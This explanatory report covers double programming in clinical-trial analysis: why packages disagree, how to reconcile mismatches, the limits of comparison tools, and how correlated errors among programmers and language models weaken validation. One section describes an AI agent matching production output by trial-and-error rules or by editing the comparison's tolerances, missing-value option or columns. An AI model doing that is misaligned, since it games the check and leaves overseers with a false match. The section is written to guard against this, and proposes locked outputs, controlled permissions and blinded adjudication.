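| Background variables | did (R) | ddml (R) | differences (Python) | csdid (Stata) | csdid2 (Stata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
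| Population trend | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Three economic variables | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The packages use the background variables partly to estimate a propensity score, p, the probability that a municipality opens a centre at a given time. They weight municipalities without a centre by p/(1 − p), so that the comparison favours those most like the municipalities with one. A score of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.99 gives 99. If the variables almost perfectly predict which municipalities open a centre (near-separation), a few municipalities can dominate the result.

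The size of the population numbers caused a second problem. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, and the calculation has to combine values around 10 billion with others below 1. In nine specifications, R's did package detected that it could not do this reliably, abandoned every calculation, and reported an effect of exactly zero with no standard error or warning. The Python package diff-diff sometimes dropped the background variables from its estimate, also without a warning.

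Cunningham's headline range of 0 to 2.38 overstates the disagreement among working packages. The zeros are failed calculations, and the 2.38 appears to come from diff-diff, which he set aside because its estimates were unusable. The scale on his chart of the other five packages ends at 1.6. Still, an effect of 0.45 in one working package and 1.15 in another would lead to different conclusions about the centres.

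He then put all the variables on a common scale and reran the scripts. The zeros disappeared, and one of them became 0.72. The five packages still disagreed, and the gap grew in the specifications with only one to three variables, including the population trend. Rescaling makes the numbers manageable but doesn't make unusual municipalities any less unusual, so near-separation remains.

The specifications also weren't identical, because did and the two Stata packages use different versions of the estimator by default. The Stata version weights municipalities more aggressively when there is near-separation. Cunningham thinks this explains csdid's high estimates, but it can't be the whole explanation, because csdid2 has the same default and gave 0.47 where csdid gave 1.15. A mistake in one of Claude's scripts could also look like a difference between packages, although the close agreement without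 the population trend makes a widespread mistake unlikely.

Similar problems turn up in ordinary use. In the Statalist forum thread *replicating drdid analysis from r in stata*, a researcher could not reproduce an R result in Stata using the same data and variables. One of the Stata package's developers suggested that R was automatically dropping observations with propensity scores above 0.995 or below 0.005.

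Commands in the same language can estimate different quantities even when they all fit successfully. In July 2026, csdid's developers compared it with other Stata commands for difference-in-differences. Most gave the same estimates on complete data without background variables. When some data were missing, the commands weighted the groups differently, so they often estimated different averages.

An AI agent may add its own variation. In a comment on *He fit the same statistical models with three different software*, a 2026 blog post about Cunningham's audit, one reader reports that coding agents invent idiosyncratic solutions as soon as a model runs into trouble. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a specification for an AI-run analysis should include what to do when a fit fails.

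### What CAMIS has covered

A programmer who finds a mismatch can look it up in CAMIS before investigating from scratch. The project has completed a first pass of its original objective, a comparison of results from SAS and R, according to a September 2026 conference session described in the American Statistical Association's *From Comparison to Confidence* (2026).

The collection still has gaps. PHUSE's update for the first quarter of 2026 listed finished pages on generalised estimating equations and on confidence intervals for one proportion and for two independent proportions. Pages on intervals for paired proportions, event rates and stratified designs were due by the end of the year, along with a comparison of accelerated failure time models, an alternative to the Cox model. A page on the weighted log-rank test was about to go online, according to CAMIS's *2026 content & conferences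 updates* (2026), the minutes of its May meeting.

CAMIS's documentation covers Python least. Its January minutes, *2026 Plans* (2026), describe the documentation as mostly about SAS and R and ask for volunteers to add Python to the comparisons. A team whose AI agent writes the validating version in Python will therefore have to trace more of the differences itself.

Finished pages need maintenance too, because open-source packages change often. CAMIS also makes mistakes. In its awards for 2025, it thanked a volunteer for correcting and expanding its earlier work on ties in Cox models (CAMIS, 2026).

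### Translating SAS programs into R with AI

Companies that move from SAS to R have years of programs to convert, and many now try to do it with language models. Zhang and Zhang, of the drug company Merck, explain that a line-by-line translation often runs but gives the wrong result because much of what a SAS program does depends on rules that don't appear in the line being translated.

R and SAS can disagree because of row order. SAS can mark the last row for each participant, and programmers use this to find baselines. This works only if an earlier step has sorted the rows by date. If the R translation leaves out that sort, it may use a row that is last in the data but not by date, and a participant's baseline could become 148 instead of 142.

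SAS and R also combine datasets differently. If a participant has two rows in each of two datasets, a SAS merge pairs the rows in order and returns two, while an ordinary R join returns all four combinations. SAS programs can also carry a value from one row to the next with the "retain" instruction. Translations tend to imitate this with loops, which may work but are hard to read and test.

Zhang and Zhang compared direct translation from SAS to R with a two-step method, in which a model first describes the SAS program in plain language, including its assumptions about sorting, joining and missing values. A person reviews this description, and the model then writes the R program from it alone.

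| | Direct translation | With a design document |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds of code generation per file | 3 | 2 |
| AI-written lines changed by a person | 55.2% | 38.4% |
| Values in the final output that agreed with SAS | 64.5% | 80.3% |

The design document helped, but about one value in five still disagreed with SAS. Zhang and Zhang don't name the model or say how many programs they tested, so the percentages may not apply to other models or larger collections of code.

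The defects that Zhang and Zhang describe are mostly in data manipulation, so a team shouldn't assume that AI translation is safe there. CAMIS's *2025 Awards* (2025), the minutes of its December meeting, reports an earlier demonstration of converting code with ChatGPT, which found that AI did well at data manipulation but needed human help with statistical methods. The minutes give no figures.

A translated program also cannot be used to validate the SAS program, because it is meant to reproduce the SAS output, including any errors. If the SAS program ignored clock times when it chose participant 101's baseline, a perfect R translation would ignore them too, and so would a program written from a design document based on the SAS code.

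### What a second language adds, and what it costs

If both versions use the same procedure in the same software, a bug in that procedure affects both, and the outputs still match. A reply to ANKH1, a user of SAS's online forum, points to a long-standing bug in SAS, which trials rely on: the LIFETEST procedure produced incorrect upper confidence limits until release 9.4M7. Two SAS programmers using an earlier release could have agreed on a wrong limit, but a validating version in R would have given them a reason to investigate. Cunningham's comparison also exposed faults in diff-diff, which he reported to its developer.

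Repeating an analysis in a second language is useful even when the software has no bug, because it shows the team which decisions the specification left to the defaults. The statistician can then choose between Efron and Breslow for a stated reason. Jen and colleagues add that a regulator's reviewer may try to reproduce a result in a different language, so the sponsor must be able to explain any difference.

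These disagreements cause false alarms. In Jen and colleagues' table for the heart attack patients, 10 of the 13 confidence intervals differ between R and SAS, and none of the differences comes from a programming error. Someone still has to trace each one before the team can dismiss it. Widening the tolerance would save that work but could hide real mistakes, since one miscoded patient might change a hazard ratio by no more than 0.001, the difference between the Efron and Breslow estimates in these data.

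A team can avoid most of these mismatches by writing the choices into the specification. For the heart attack analysis, one line naming the method for ties and the scale for the intervals would have removed the differences in all 10 intervals. Jen and colleagues recommend comparing the software's documentation during planning and recording the versions and packages used. The specification should also say what to report when a survival curve ends flat at one half or a model fails to fit, because programs set to the same options may still differ in those cases.

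Repeating an analysis in a second language is most useful for fitted models, where many choices are hidden in the software. It is less useful for catching a misread specification, because an AI model that takes "before the first dose" to mean an earlier day can make the same mistake in R, SAS or Python.

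## How are two conflicting results reconciled?

A second invented trial of a blood pressure drug illustrates a reconciliation from start to finish. The production version gives an average change in systolic pressure of −8.4 mmHg in 120 patients, and the validating version gives −8.1 mmHg in 118 patients.

The patient counts differ, which suggests that the programs diverged when selecting patients, before they calculated the averages. Both may calculate averages correctly, so the code for that step is a poor place to start.

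### Finding the first difference

The programmers first confirm that both versions read the same data. Trial databases change as sites send in new records, so one programmer may have used Monday's copy and the other Friday's. Comparing the files' hashes is more reliable than comparing their dates, which can change when a file is copied. A hash is a short code computed from a file's entire contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. *A Non-Destructive Methodological Framework for Modernizing Legacy Clinical Reporting Systems* (Yan, 2026) describes a system that runs a drug company's old and new SAS reporting programs side by side. The system loads the data for both from one place, and the new pipeline records a hash of every input. In the invented trial, the hashes agree.

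Next, the programmers compare the number of records and the keys. A key is the column or columns that identify each row, such as patient number and visit. Here the production dataset contains two patients, 031 and 087, who are missing from the validating dataset.

They then compare the intermediate datasets in the order the programs created them. One early difference can cause dozens of later ones, so they look for the first. Both versions start with the same raw readings and the same 120 treated patients. The versions first differ in the baseline dataset, where patients 031 and 087 have a value in the production version and a blank in the validating version. Without a baseline, the validating program could not calculate a change for these patients, so it left both out of the average.

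Programs' intermediate outputs sometimes disagree as early as the first step. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, reviews a 2019 study by Malik and colleagues of programs that turn sonar echoes into maps of the seabed. The finished maps often differed by more than 5 decibels, so the team asked the developers for outputs from two earlier stages. The programs already disagreed widely at the first of these, just after reading the raw data.

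In the invented trial, the programmers look at the raw rows for the two patients. Nurses measured everyone once before treatment, at an earlier visit for 118 patients but on the day of the first dose for patients 031 and 087. The specification defines baseline as the last value before the first dose, but the data contain dates and no times. The production program accepted readings dated on or before the dosing day, while the validating program accepted only those from earlier days.

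Before anyone changes anything, the programmers should check that this cause explains the whole difference. The changes in the 118 shared patients add up to −956, a mean of −8.1. Pressure fell by 25 in one of the other two patients and by 27 in the other, which brings the total to −1,008 and the mean across all 120 patients to −8.4. The two patients therefore explain the whole difference. If adding them had given −8.3, there would have been a second cause to find.

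### Why the fix belongs in the specification

The validating programmer could make the outputs match by changing "before" to "on or before" in one line of code, but the specification would still be ambiguous. Another programmer who later uses the same sentence to find baseline cholesterol could exclude the same two patients.

The question should go to the trial statistician instead, as it did for participant 101 in the earlier example. Suppose the trial's protocol told nurses to measure blood pressure before giving the first dose, so the statistician accepts readings from the dosing day. Someone then rewrites the rule as "the last value on or before the day of the first dose" and notes the reason. Both programs run again from the raw data. The production program is included because it may have applied a different rule elsewhere.

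If the protocol had allowed nurses to measure after the dose, a reading from that day might already have reflected the drug's effect. The statistician might then have excluded both patients, and the production program would have had to change.

### What comparison tools leave out

Jen and colleagues recall that programmers once compared printed tables by eye. Most now use a tool such as SAS's PROC COMPARE. According to SAS's *Comparisons Using PROC COMPARE*, the procedure matches rows by position or by a key, which SAS calls an ID variable. It then compares values only in the rows and columns that have a match.

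This can hide the problem in the invented trial, where the 118 shared patients have identical values in both datasets. If the programmer matches rows by patient number, SAS finishes with the note "No unequal values were found. All values compared are exactly equal." This is true of the values SAS compared, but only the counts further up the page show that two patients are missing.

Horstman and Muller (2013), in *Don't Get Blindsided by PROC COMPARE*, show four pairs of differing datasets for which PROC COMPARE prints the same note. In one pair, a column is missing from one dataset, and in another, a row is missing. In a third, every laboratory result differs by 10, so an albumin of 3.6 in one dataset is 13.6 in the other. SAS skips that column because one dataset stores the results as numbers and the other as text.

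The fourth pair has a mismatched key. One dataset records a dose of 6 at a patient's second visit, and the other records a dose of 7 at the third. The programmer set SAS to match rows by patient and visit, so both rows go unmatched and SAS never compares the doses.

Leaving out the key causes the opposite problem. If patient 031 is missing from one dataset, matching by position compares patient 032 with 031, 033 with 032, and so on. The R package diffdf, which grew out of quality control in the drug industry as a lighter alternative to PROC COMPARE, also matches by row number unless the programmer names a key. According to its guide, two identical datasets sorted differently can then appear to differ in every row. Such a false alarm wastes time, but someone will probably notice it.

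SAS also produces a return code that is harder to misread than the note. *Speeding Up Your Validation Process* (Cheng, 2026) explains that SAS assigns a number to each of 16 possible problems and returns the sum for those it finds. Zero means it found none, a total from 1 to 63 means only attributes such as labels or column lengths differ, and 64 or more means something serious. In Cheng's example, which has extra rows, an extra column and a column with conflicting types, SAS prints the reassuring note but returns 10,368.

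### How close is close enough?

Computers round most fractions, so two correct programs may produce values that differ in the fifteenth digit. A tolerance tells the tool to ignore such differences. An absolute tolerance limits the difference itself, |x − y|. A relative tolerance limits the difference divided by the average size of the two values. The same limit of 0.001 can give opposite verdicts:

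| Values compared | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Absolute limit of 0.001 | Relative limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressures of 142 and 142.1 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | Different | Equal |
| p-values of 0.0004 and 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | Equal | Different |
| Changes of 0 and 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 2 | Equal | Different |

In the second row, the absolute limit passes two p-values even though one is more than twice the other. In the third, the relative limit flags what is probably rounding, because any error is large relative to zero. SAS lets programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid this.

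The two tools apply a tolerance differently. According to an older SAS manual, PROC COMPARE requires exact equality by default but uses a relative test once the programmer sets a limit. The R tool divides the difference by a fixed scale, which is 1 unless the programmer changes it, so its test is absolute. *Dataframe Difference Tool*, by Gower-Page and Martin, lists its default limit as the square root of the computer's precision, or about 0.000000015. If a team copies a limit of 0.001 from SAS to R, 142 and 142.1 would therefore pass in SAS but fail in R.

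A relative tolerance of 5% would have hidden the problem in the invented trial, because the averages differ by 3.6% and the patient counts by 1.7%. No single tolerance suits every column. The R package ksCompare accepts a separate tolerance for each column, according to its manual, *Smart Data Frame Comparison in the Spirit of SAS PROC COMPARE* (2026).

SAS normally treats a blank as different from any number, but its NOMISSING option treats a blank as equal to any value. With that option on, participant 103's blank baseline in the earlier example would have matched the correct value of 151.

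### Classifying the cause and choosing who decides

The type of discrepancy gives a clue to its cause. In *Applications of PROC COMPARE to Parallel Programming and other projects*, Iyengar (2025) links different numbers of rows to a faulty merge or filter, and a missing column to an instruction that dropped it. Different values suggest a mistake in deriving or recoding a variable, and cut-off text suggests a column that is too short. These clues are only starting points. The missing rows in the invented trial came from a filter, as Iyengar's guide would suggest, but the filter followed a reasonable reading of the specification.

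Most discrepancies have one of five causes. A sensible division of responsibility gives each decision to the person with the knowledge and authority to make it:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data version | The input files have different hashes | Data manager, who knows which copy is current | The version that read the wrong copy |
| Coding error | One program breaks a clear rule | The programmer who wrote it, with the lead's agreement | That program |
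| Reading of the specification | Both programs follow a reasonable reading | Trial statistician | The specification, then any program that departs from it |
| Software default | Both programs use the named method with different settings | Trial statistician | The specification and the settings |
| Numerical noise | Tiny differences remain after the programmers have aligned the settings | Statistician, who sets the tolerance in advance | Nothing |

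The same discrepancy can have different causes. If the specification had already said "on or before the day of the first dose", the validating program would have contained a coding error. The results would still have been −8.4 and −8.1, but only one program would have needed to change. A programmer who misses a clear sentence has a reason to call it ambiguous, so someone else should read it before the team accepts that explanation.

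The definition of a variable can matter more than the statistical method. Wilson summarises a 2021 study by Schweinsberg and colleagues, in which analysts tested the same two hypotheses on the same data. The analysts chose their own definitions, such as whether to measure a scientist's status by job title or by citations. Some of the 29 usable analyses found significant effects in opposite directions, and the definitions explained differences in the results that statistical choices did not. Trial programmers should disagree less because they work from a shared specification, which these analysts lacked, but the finding is still a reason to check definitions before model settings.

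In his comparison of old and new reporting programs, Yan sorts failures by cause because each kind needs a different fix. For example, a wrong file path is an infrastructure error, while a percentage with a different denominator is a semantic error. He tested 14 types of report from one trial and set a target of 80% matching cells. At first 8 reports reached the target, and after 72 fixes to the new system, 11 did. Yan says the other three fell short because the old programs put treatments in rows instead of columns, and that the new values are correct.

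An 80% target may help a team track its progress in replacing old software, but it would be far too low for validating a trial result, because a report can pass with a fifth of its cells still different, and one of those cells might contain the main result.

### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Oil companies process recordings of underground echoes to decide where to drill. In the early 1990s, they used about 15 large software packages that competing firms had developed separately, all in Fortran and from the same or similar published algorithms. Les Hatton and A. Roberts processed the same recording with nine of these packages. They wrote in the abstract of their 1994 paper that they believed this was the largest N-version experiment yet.

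*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and Roberts compared the packages. A 46-page document fixed the order of processing and every setting. The data passed through 14 steps, and they compared the packages' outputs after each one. They also wrote two independent versions of the comparison software.

After the first step, which only read and reformatted the data, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from two subtle errors that the developers later confirmed. By the fourth step, the packages differed by around 8%. The difference rose to 30–100% in the steps with heavy computation, fell to about 20% when a later step compressed the data, and reached around 100% by the end. Agreement dropped from six significant figures to one, although geologists needed two or three. Hatton says the remaining differences could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

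Differences between computers could not explain the disagreement, because in an earlier test a single package gave results that matched to four figures on different machines. Many outputs also contained a typical programming mistake, a shift of one or two positions along the recording. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before measuring the disagreement, so the percentages don't include them.

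Hatton and Roberts reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in every case. Correcting the fault made the discrepancy disappear. Hatton concludes that software faults caused the disagreement in general, but the evidence is stronger for the discrepancies they traced than for the rest, and he doesn't say how many they traced. The packages also ran 20 company-specific algorithms with looser definitions, and the spread was two to seven times worse for these. Hatton suspects that differences in specification added to the effect of the coding errors.

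The experiment also shows that agreement between packages does not prove them correct. Hatton reports in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that each correction brought the packages closer together, but that nobody could say what they were converging on. Even drilling could not settle the question, because drilling disturbs the rock. The corrections were still worth making because each one removed a fault that the developers could identify in the code.

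### How matching destroys independence

A programmer can also make two outputs match without finding any error. In the usual routine Iyengar describes, programmers debug and compare again until the outputs agree, whether or not they are right. If the validating programmer can see the production values and has a deadline, the quickest way to finish is to try different rules until one reproduces those values.

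Suppose a dataset has 100 derived variables, and the two programmers each get a different five wrong. The first comparison lists ten discrepancies. If the programmers trace each one to its cause, they correct all ten errors. If the validating programmer adopts the production value each time, the five errors in the validating version disappear, but the five in the production version remain as false agreements. In both cases, the tracker records ten resolved discrepancies and a perfect match.

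Finnemeyer and Phares warn about this kind of reverse-engineering but don't measure how often it happens. A final match can't reveal it, because only the first comparison involves two results that neither programmer has adjusted to fit the other's.

Yan made all 72 fixes in the new system, and the project's score measured how closely that system agreed with the old one. This is reasonable for a company that wants to preserve the behaviour of programs it has already validated. But a fix that copied a mistake from the old system would have raised the score just as much as one that corrected a mistake in the new system.

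### When the second programmer is an AI agent

An AI agent told to make its output match the production dataset has the same incentive as the hurried programmer, because a match counts as success. The agent runs the comparison, revises its code and tries again. It could return to the specification and find that "before the first dose" has two meanings. It could also try one date rule after another until the patient count reaches 120, which it can do much faster than a person. An agent may not need to guess, as in Yan and Zhang's test, where the validating program took a missing rule from the reference dataset.

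If the agent can also edit the comparison program, it could loosen the tolerance, turn on NOMISSING or drop a column that doesn't match. Each of these changes could produce the note that all values are equal without correcting anything.

The agent should therefore be told to find the cause of each discrepancy. It could report the first dataset in which the discrepancy appears, quote the sentence of the specification that settles it, and say which program departs from that sentence. If no sentence settles it, the agent should leave the discrepancy open and send the question to the statistician.

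Finding problems in one table is easier than explaining why two versions differ. Yan asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for anomalies in a table of side effects. It found all five patterns he expected, with no false alarms. It also checked that the total for each body system was consistent with the counts for its individual side effects. But the model had only one version of the table, so the test doesn't show whether it could trace the difference between −8.4 and −8.1 to two patients.

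One safeguard that works for both people and agents is to lock the validating version's code and output before anyone compares them with the production version. The team can then report how many values matched on the first attempt, and a reviewer can see how each programmer originally interpreted the specification.

The second is blinded adjudication. The statistician would see the two readings of "before the first dose" labelled A and B, but not the averages or which reading the production program used. Otherwise the statistician would know that including the two patients makes the drug look slightly better, and might be tempted to choose that reading. Benjamin-Chung and colleagues' shuffled treatment labels guard against a similar temptation.

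For every change, the team should also record the cause, the relevant sentence of the specification, who made the decision and the expected effect on the numbers. For patients 031 and 087, the entry would list an expected rise from 118 to 120 patients and an expected move from −8.1 to −8.4. The rerun then tests the explanation. If an entry reads only "changed to match production", the team should reopen the discrepancy.

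With an agent, the team can enforce more of this through file permissions. Someone other than the agent should control the comparison program, its key and its tolerances. The agent can receive a list of the patients and variables that differ, without the production values. Withholding the values slows honest debugging, since the size of a difference is often a good clue to its cause. The team could reveal them after the agent has committed to an explanation, and record both the explanation and the time of the release.

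## How much does agreement between two versions prove?

Reconciliation deals only with the values that differ. The number of matching values that are wrong depends on how often both versions are wrong about the same value, and on whether their errors give the same result.

### The chance that both versions are wrong

Each version scores 1 for a value it gets wrong and 0 for a value it gets right. Its average score is its error rate, p1 for the first version and p2 for the second. The product of the two scores on a value is 1 only when both versions are wrong, so the average product is the chance that both are wrong.

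If the errors are unrelated, that average is simply p1·p2. If they tend to occur together, it is larger, and statisticians call the excess the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two scores' standard deviations gives the correlation, written ρ (rho). A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study AI models that judge the same claims. It applies equally to two versions of a trial dataset. Suppose each version gets 5% of the values wrong. The first term is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the square root is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%:

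| Error correlation (ρ) | Both versions wrong | Share of the first version's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.44% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The last column is 1 − (chance that both are wrong ÷ 5%). Even a correlation of 0.25 makes joint errors nearly six times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated.

The two versions also cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%, where both would be wrong on 0.5% of cases if the errors were unrelated, and on 5% at most. The comparison can therefore miss up to ten times as many errors when the errors are related.

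### When the two wrong values also match

The formula doesn't account for the fact that a joint error goes undetected only if both versions give the same wrong value. Suppose a participant's correct baseline is 150, but one program picks the wrong visit and gives 142, while the other mishandles a repeat reading and gives 161. The comparison still lists a discrepancy. For participant 102 in the earlier example, by contrast, both programs gave the same wrong value, 156, so the comparison found no discrepancy.

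Unrelated errors rarely produce the same wrong number, but errors with a single cause, such as a shared misreading of the specification, usually do. In a yes-or-no column such as the treatment-emergent flag, even unrelated errors in the same record will match, because only one wrong value is possible.

Given this factor, we can calculate how likely a matching value is to be wrong. If each version has an error rate of 5% and the correlation between their errors is 0.25, both are right on 91.4% of values and both are wrong on 1.44%. If wrong values always match, 1.5% of the matching values are wrong. If they match one time in ten, only 0.16% are. The figure was 5% before the comparison, so a match is good evidence in either case, but its strength varies tenfold. In practice, the correlation and the chance that wrong values match rise together, because a shared cause leads programmers to make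 the same mistakes on the same rows.

Much of the theory comes from engineering, where disagreement between versions can itself be a failure. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, count all joint errors as failures, whether or not the wrong outputs match, and call them "coincident errors". They had systems such as flight control in mind and assumed that nothing could step in safely when the versions disagreed. A trial team can stop and investigate a disagreement, so joint failure rates from this literature overstate the risk of an undetected error in a trial.

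### Why errors overlap without any contact

Eckhardt and Lee showed that two programmers who never communicate still tend to fail together if some parts of the task are harder than others. They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall. But they land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

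For programs, the condition is the input. Eckhardt and Lee define its difficulty as the share of all the programmers who might do the job that would get it wrong. For one input with difficulty θ, two programmers chosen at random both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what unrelated errors would produce. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Here is an invented dataset with an overall error rate of 5%, in which a tenth of the values are hard:

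| Values | Share of dataset | One version wrong | Both wrong | Matching values that are wrong, if wrong values always match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% | 1.8% |

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of values instead of 1.69%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modeling software design diversity* that when one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to have failed too. In this dataset, 82% of the first version's errors are in the hard tenth of values. The second version therefore has a 34% chance of being wrong on a value that the first got wrong, compared with 5% on a value picked at random.

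Matches on easy values here are almost certainly correct, but a third of the matches on hard values are wrong. An overall match rate doesn't show this difference. Baselines and partial dates are likely to be hard values, and a participant's sex is likely to be an easy one, so a thousand matches on sex are not evidence that the baselines are right.

The correlation in this example is 0.30, but it comes entirely from mixing easy and hard values. Within either group alone, it would be zero. A correlation measured on one set of tasks therefore depends on the tasks as well as the two programmers, and may not hold for another set.

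Adding a third version helps less than it would if the versions' errors were unrelated. All three would be wrong on 0.69% of values, rather than 0.0125%. Eckhardt and Lee modeled a hypothetical population of programs with a low average failure rate, where a majority vote decides the output. They needed 17 versions to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, while five would be enough under the usual assumption of unrelated failures. They chose the distribution of difficulty themselves, without real data, so the size of the gap is only an illustration.

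Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that the model describes averages, so a particular pair of programs may do much better or worse. They also considered it practically impossible to estimate the difficulty of an input, because that would take many separately written programs. With coding agents, a team could now generate dozens of versions and see which values vary. But a value that every version gets wrong in the same way would not vary, so it would look easy.

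### Making the second version different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programmers come from the same population and find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by deliberately different methods. One team might use another programming language or another way of testing, for example. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input:

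P(both fail) = (mean difficulty with A) × (mean difficulty with B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A produces errors in 41% of one tenth of the values, method B in 41% of a different tenth, and each in 1% of the rest. Each method has an overall error rate of 5%, but both versions are wrong on the same 0.09% of values, which is less than if their errors were unrelated. If the two hard tenths overlap by half, both versions are wrong on 0.89% of values, about half of the original 1.69%.

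Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but they think it reasonable to expect some benefit from different methods if the methods are equally reliable. A very different method can make things worse if it is much less reliable. If method B produced errors in 40% of values, unrelated to A's errors, both versions would be wrong on 2% of values. With a second version by method A instead, both would be wrong on 1.69%, and there would be far fewer false alarms.

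### Estimating hidden errors from discrepancies

A trial team can't directly count the steps that both programmers got wrong, but Zheng's model of double programming estimates that number from the discrepancies the team can count. The model treats the two programmers' mistakes as unrelated. If two equally careful programmers produce D discrepancies in a program of n steps, each has made about D/2 mistakes. Each programmer's chance of getting a given step wrong is then D/(2n), and the expected number of steps that both got wrong is about n × (D/(2n))², or D²/(4n).

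For 6,000 steps and 120 discrepancies, the estimate is 0.6 hidden errors. Doubling the discrepancies to 240 quadruples the estimate to 2.4. The estimate is too high when one programmer makes more mistakes than the other. In Zheng's simulations, it was about three times the true number when one programmer made nine times as many mistakes as the other.

Zheng also concludes that programmers with similar styles, ability and knowledge are more likely to share an undetectable error. That is plausible, but the mathematics shows only that, for a fixed total number of mistakes, joint mistakes are most common when the two programmers make equally many. Similar knowledge would matter by making their mistakes correlated, which the model excludes by assumption.

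Unequal difficulty makes the estimate of hidden errors far too low. For example, a tenth of the 6,000 steps could have an error rate of 9.1% and the rest 0.1%, which keeps the average at 1%. The programmers would then produce about 110 discrepancies, only slightly fewer than the 119 expected if all steps were equally difficult. Zheng's method would still predict about half a hidden error, while the true expected number is five.

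A team could spot the problem if its tracker recorded where each discrepancy arose, because 99 of the 110 would be in the hard tenth of the steps. Applying the same rule to those 600 steps alone gives about four hidden errors, close to the true number. A team that rechecks matching values should therefore start with the variables that produced the most discrepancies, although a misreading shared by both programmers may produce none.

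### How often language models are wrong together

Researchers can measure shared errors directly on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is the factor missing from the formula. The average was 60% in the first collection, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% in the second, where random choice would give 13%.

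Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A team that paired those two because they came from different vendors could have compared their answers and still missed almost all of the errors on those questions.

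More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The questions may explain part of this. A strong model can rule out the implausible options, so when it errs, it is left with the most plausible wrong one. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share a wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Ordinary error correlation treats two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Their measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 65.3% of them, 64% because both are right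 and 1.3% because both choose the same wrong option by chance. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of questions, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A CAPA of zero would mean no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

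*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation ρ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. A standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. By this formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and two models with the same correlation would be worth 1.4.

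When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their votes had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost certainly have been right. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that a minority of people also chose. That makes the test more relevant to double programming, where two programmers can share a reasonable interpretation that the statistician did not intend.

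Newer models show similar correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of easier tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Chen also gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs would predict, so a low correlation between two models is a poor guide to what a larger group will miss.

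### Why accuracy can matter more than difference

These correlations are a reason to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much that helps by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge claims as true or false, and counting how often two models accepted the same false claim. With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree.

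Their main comparison of model families used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the claim. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

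This is partly because the different-family pairs included weaker models. Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, there was still a gain of about one percentage point with the first type of probe and none with the second. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so we can predict little about how a pair will perform from the fact that its models come from different families.

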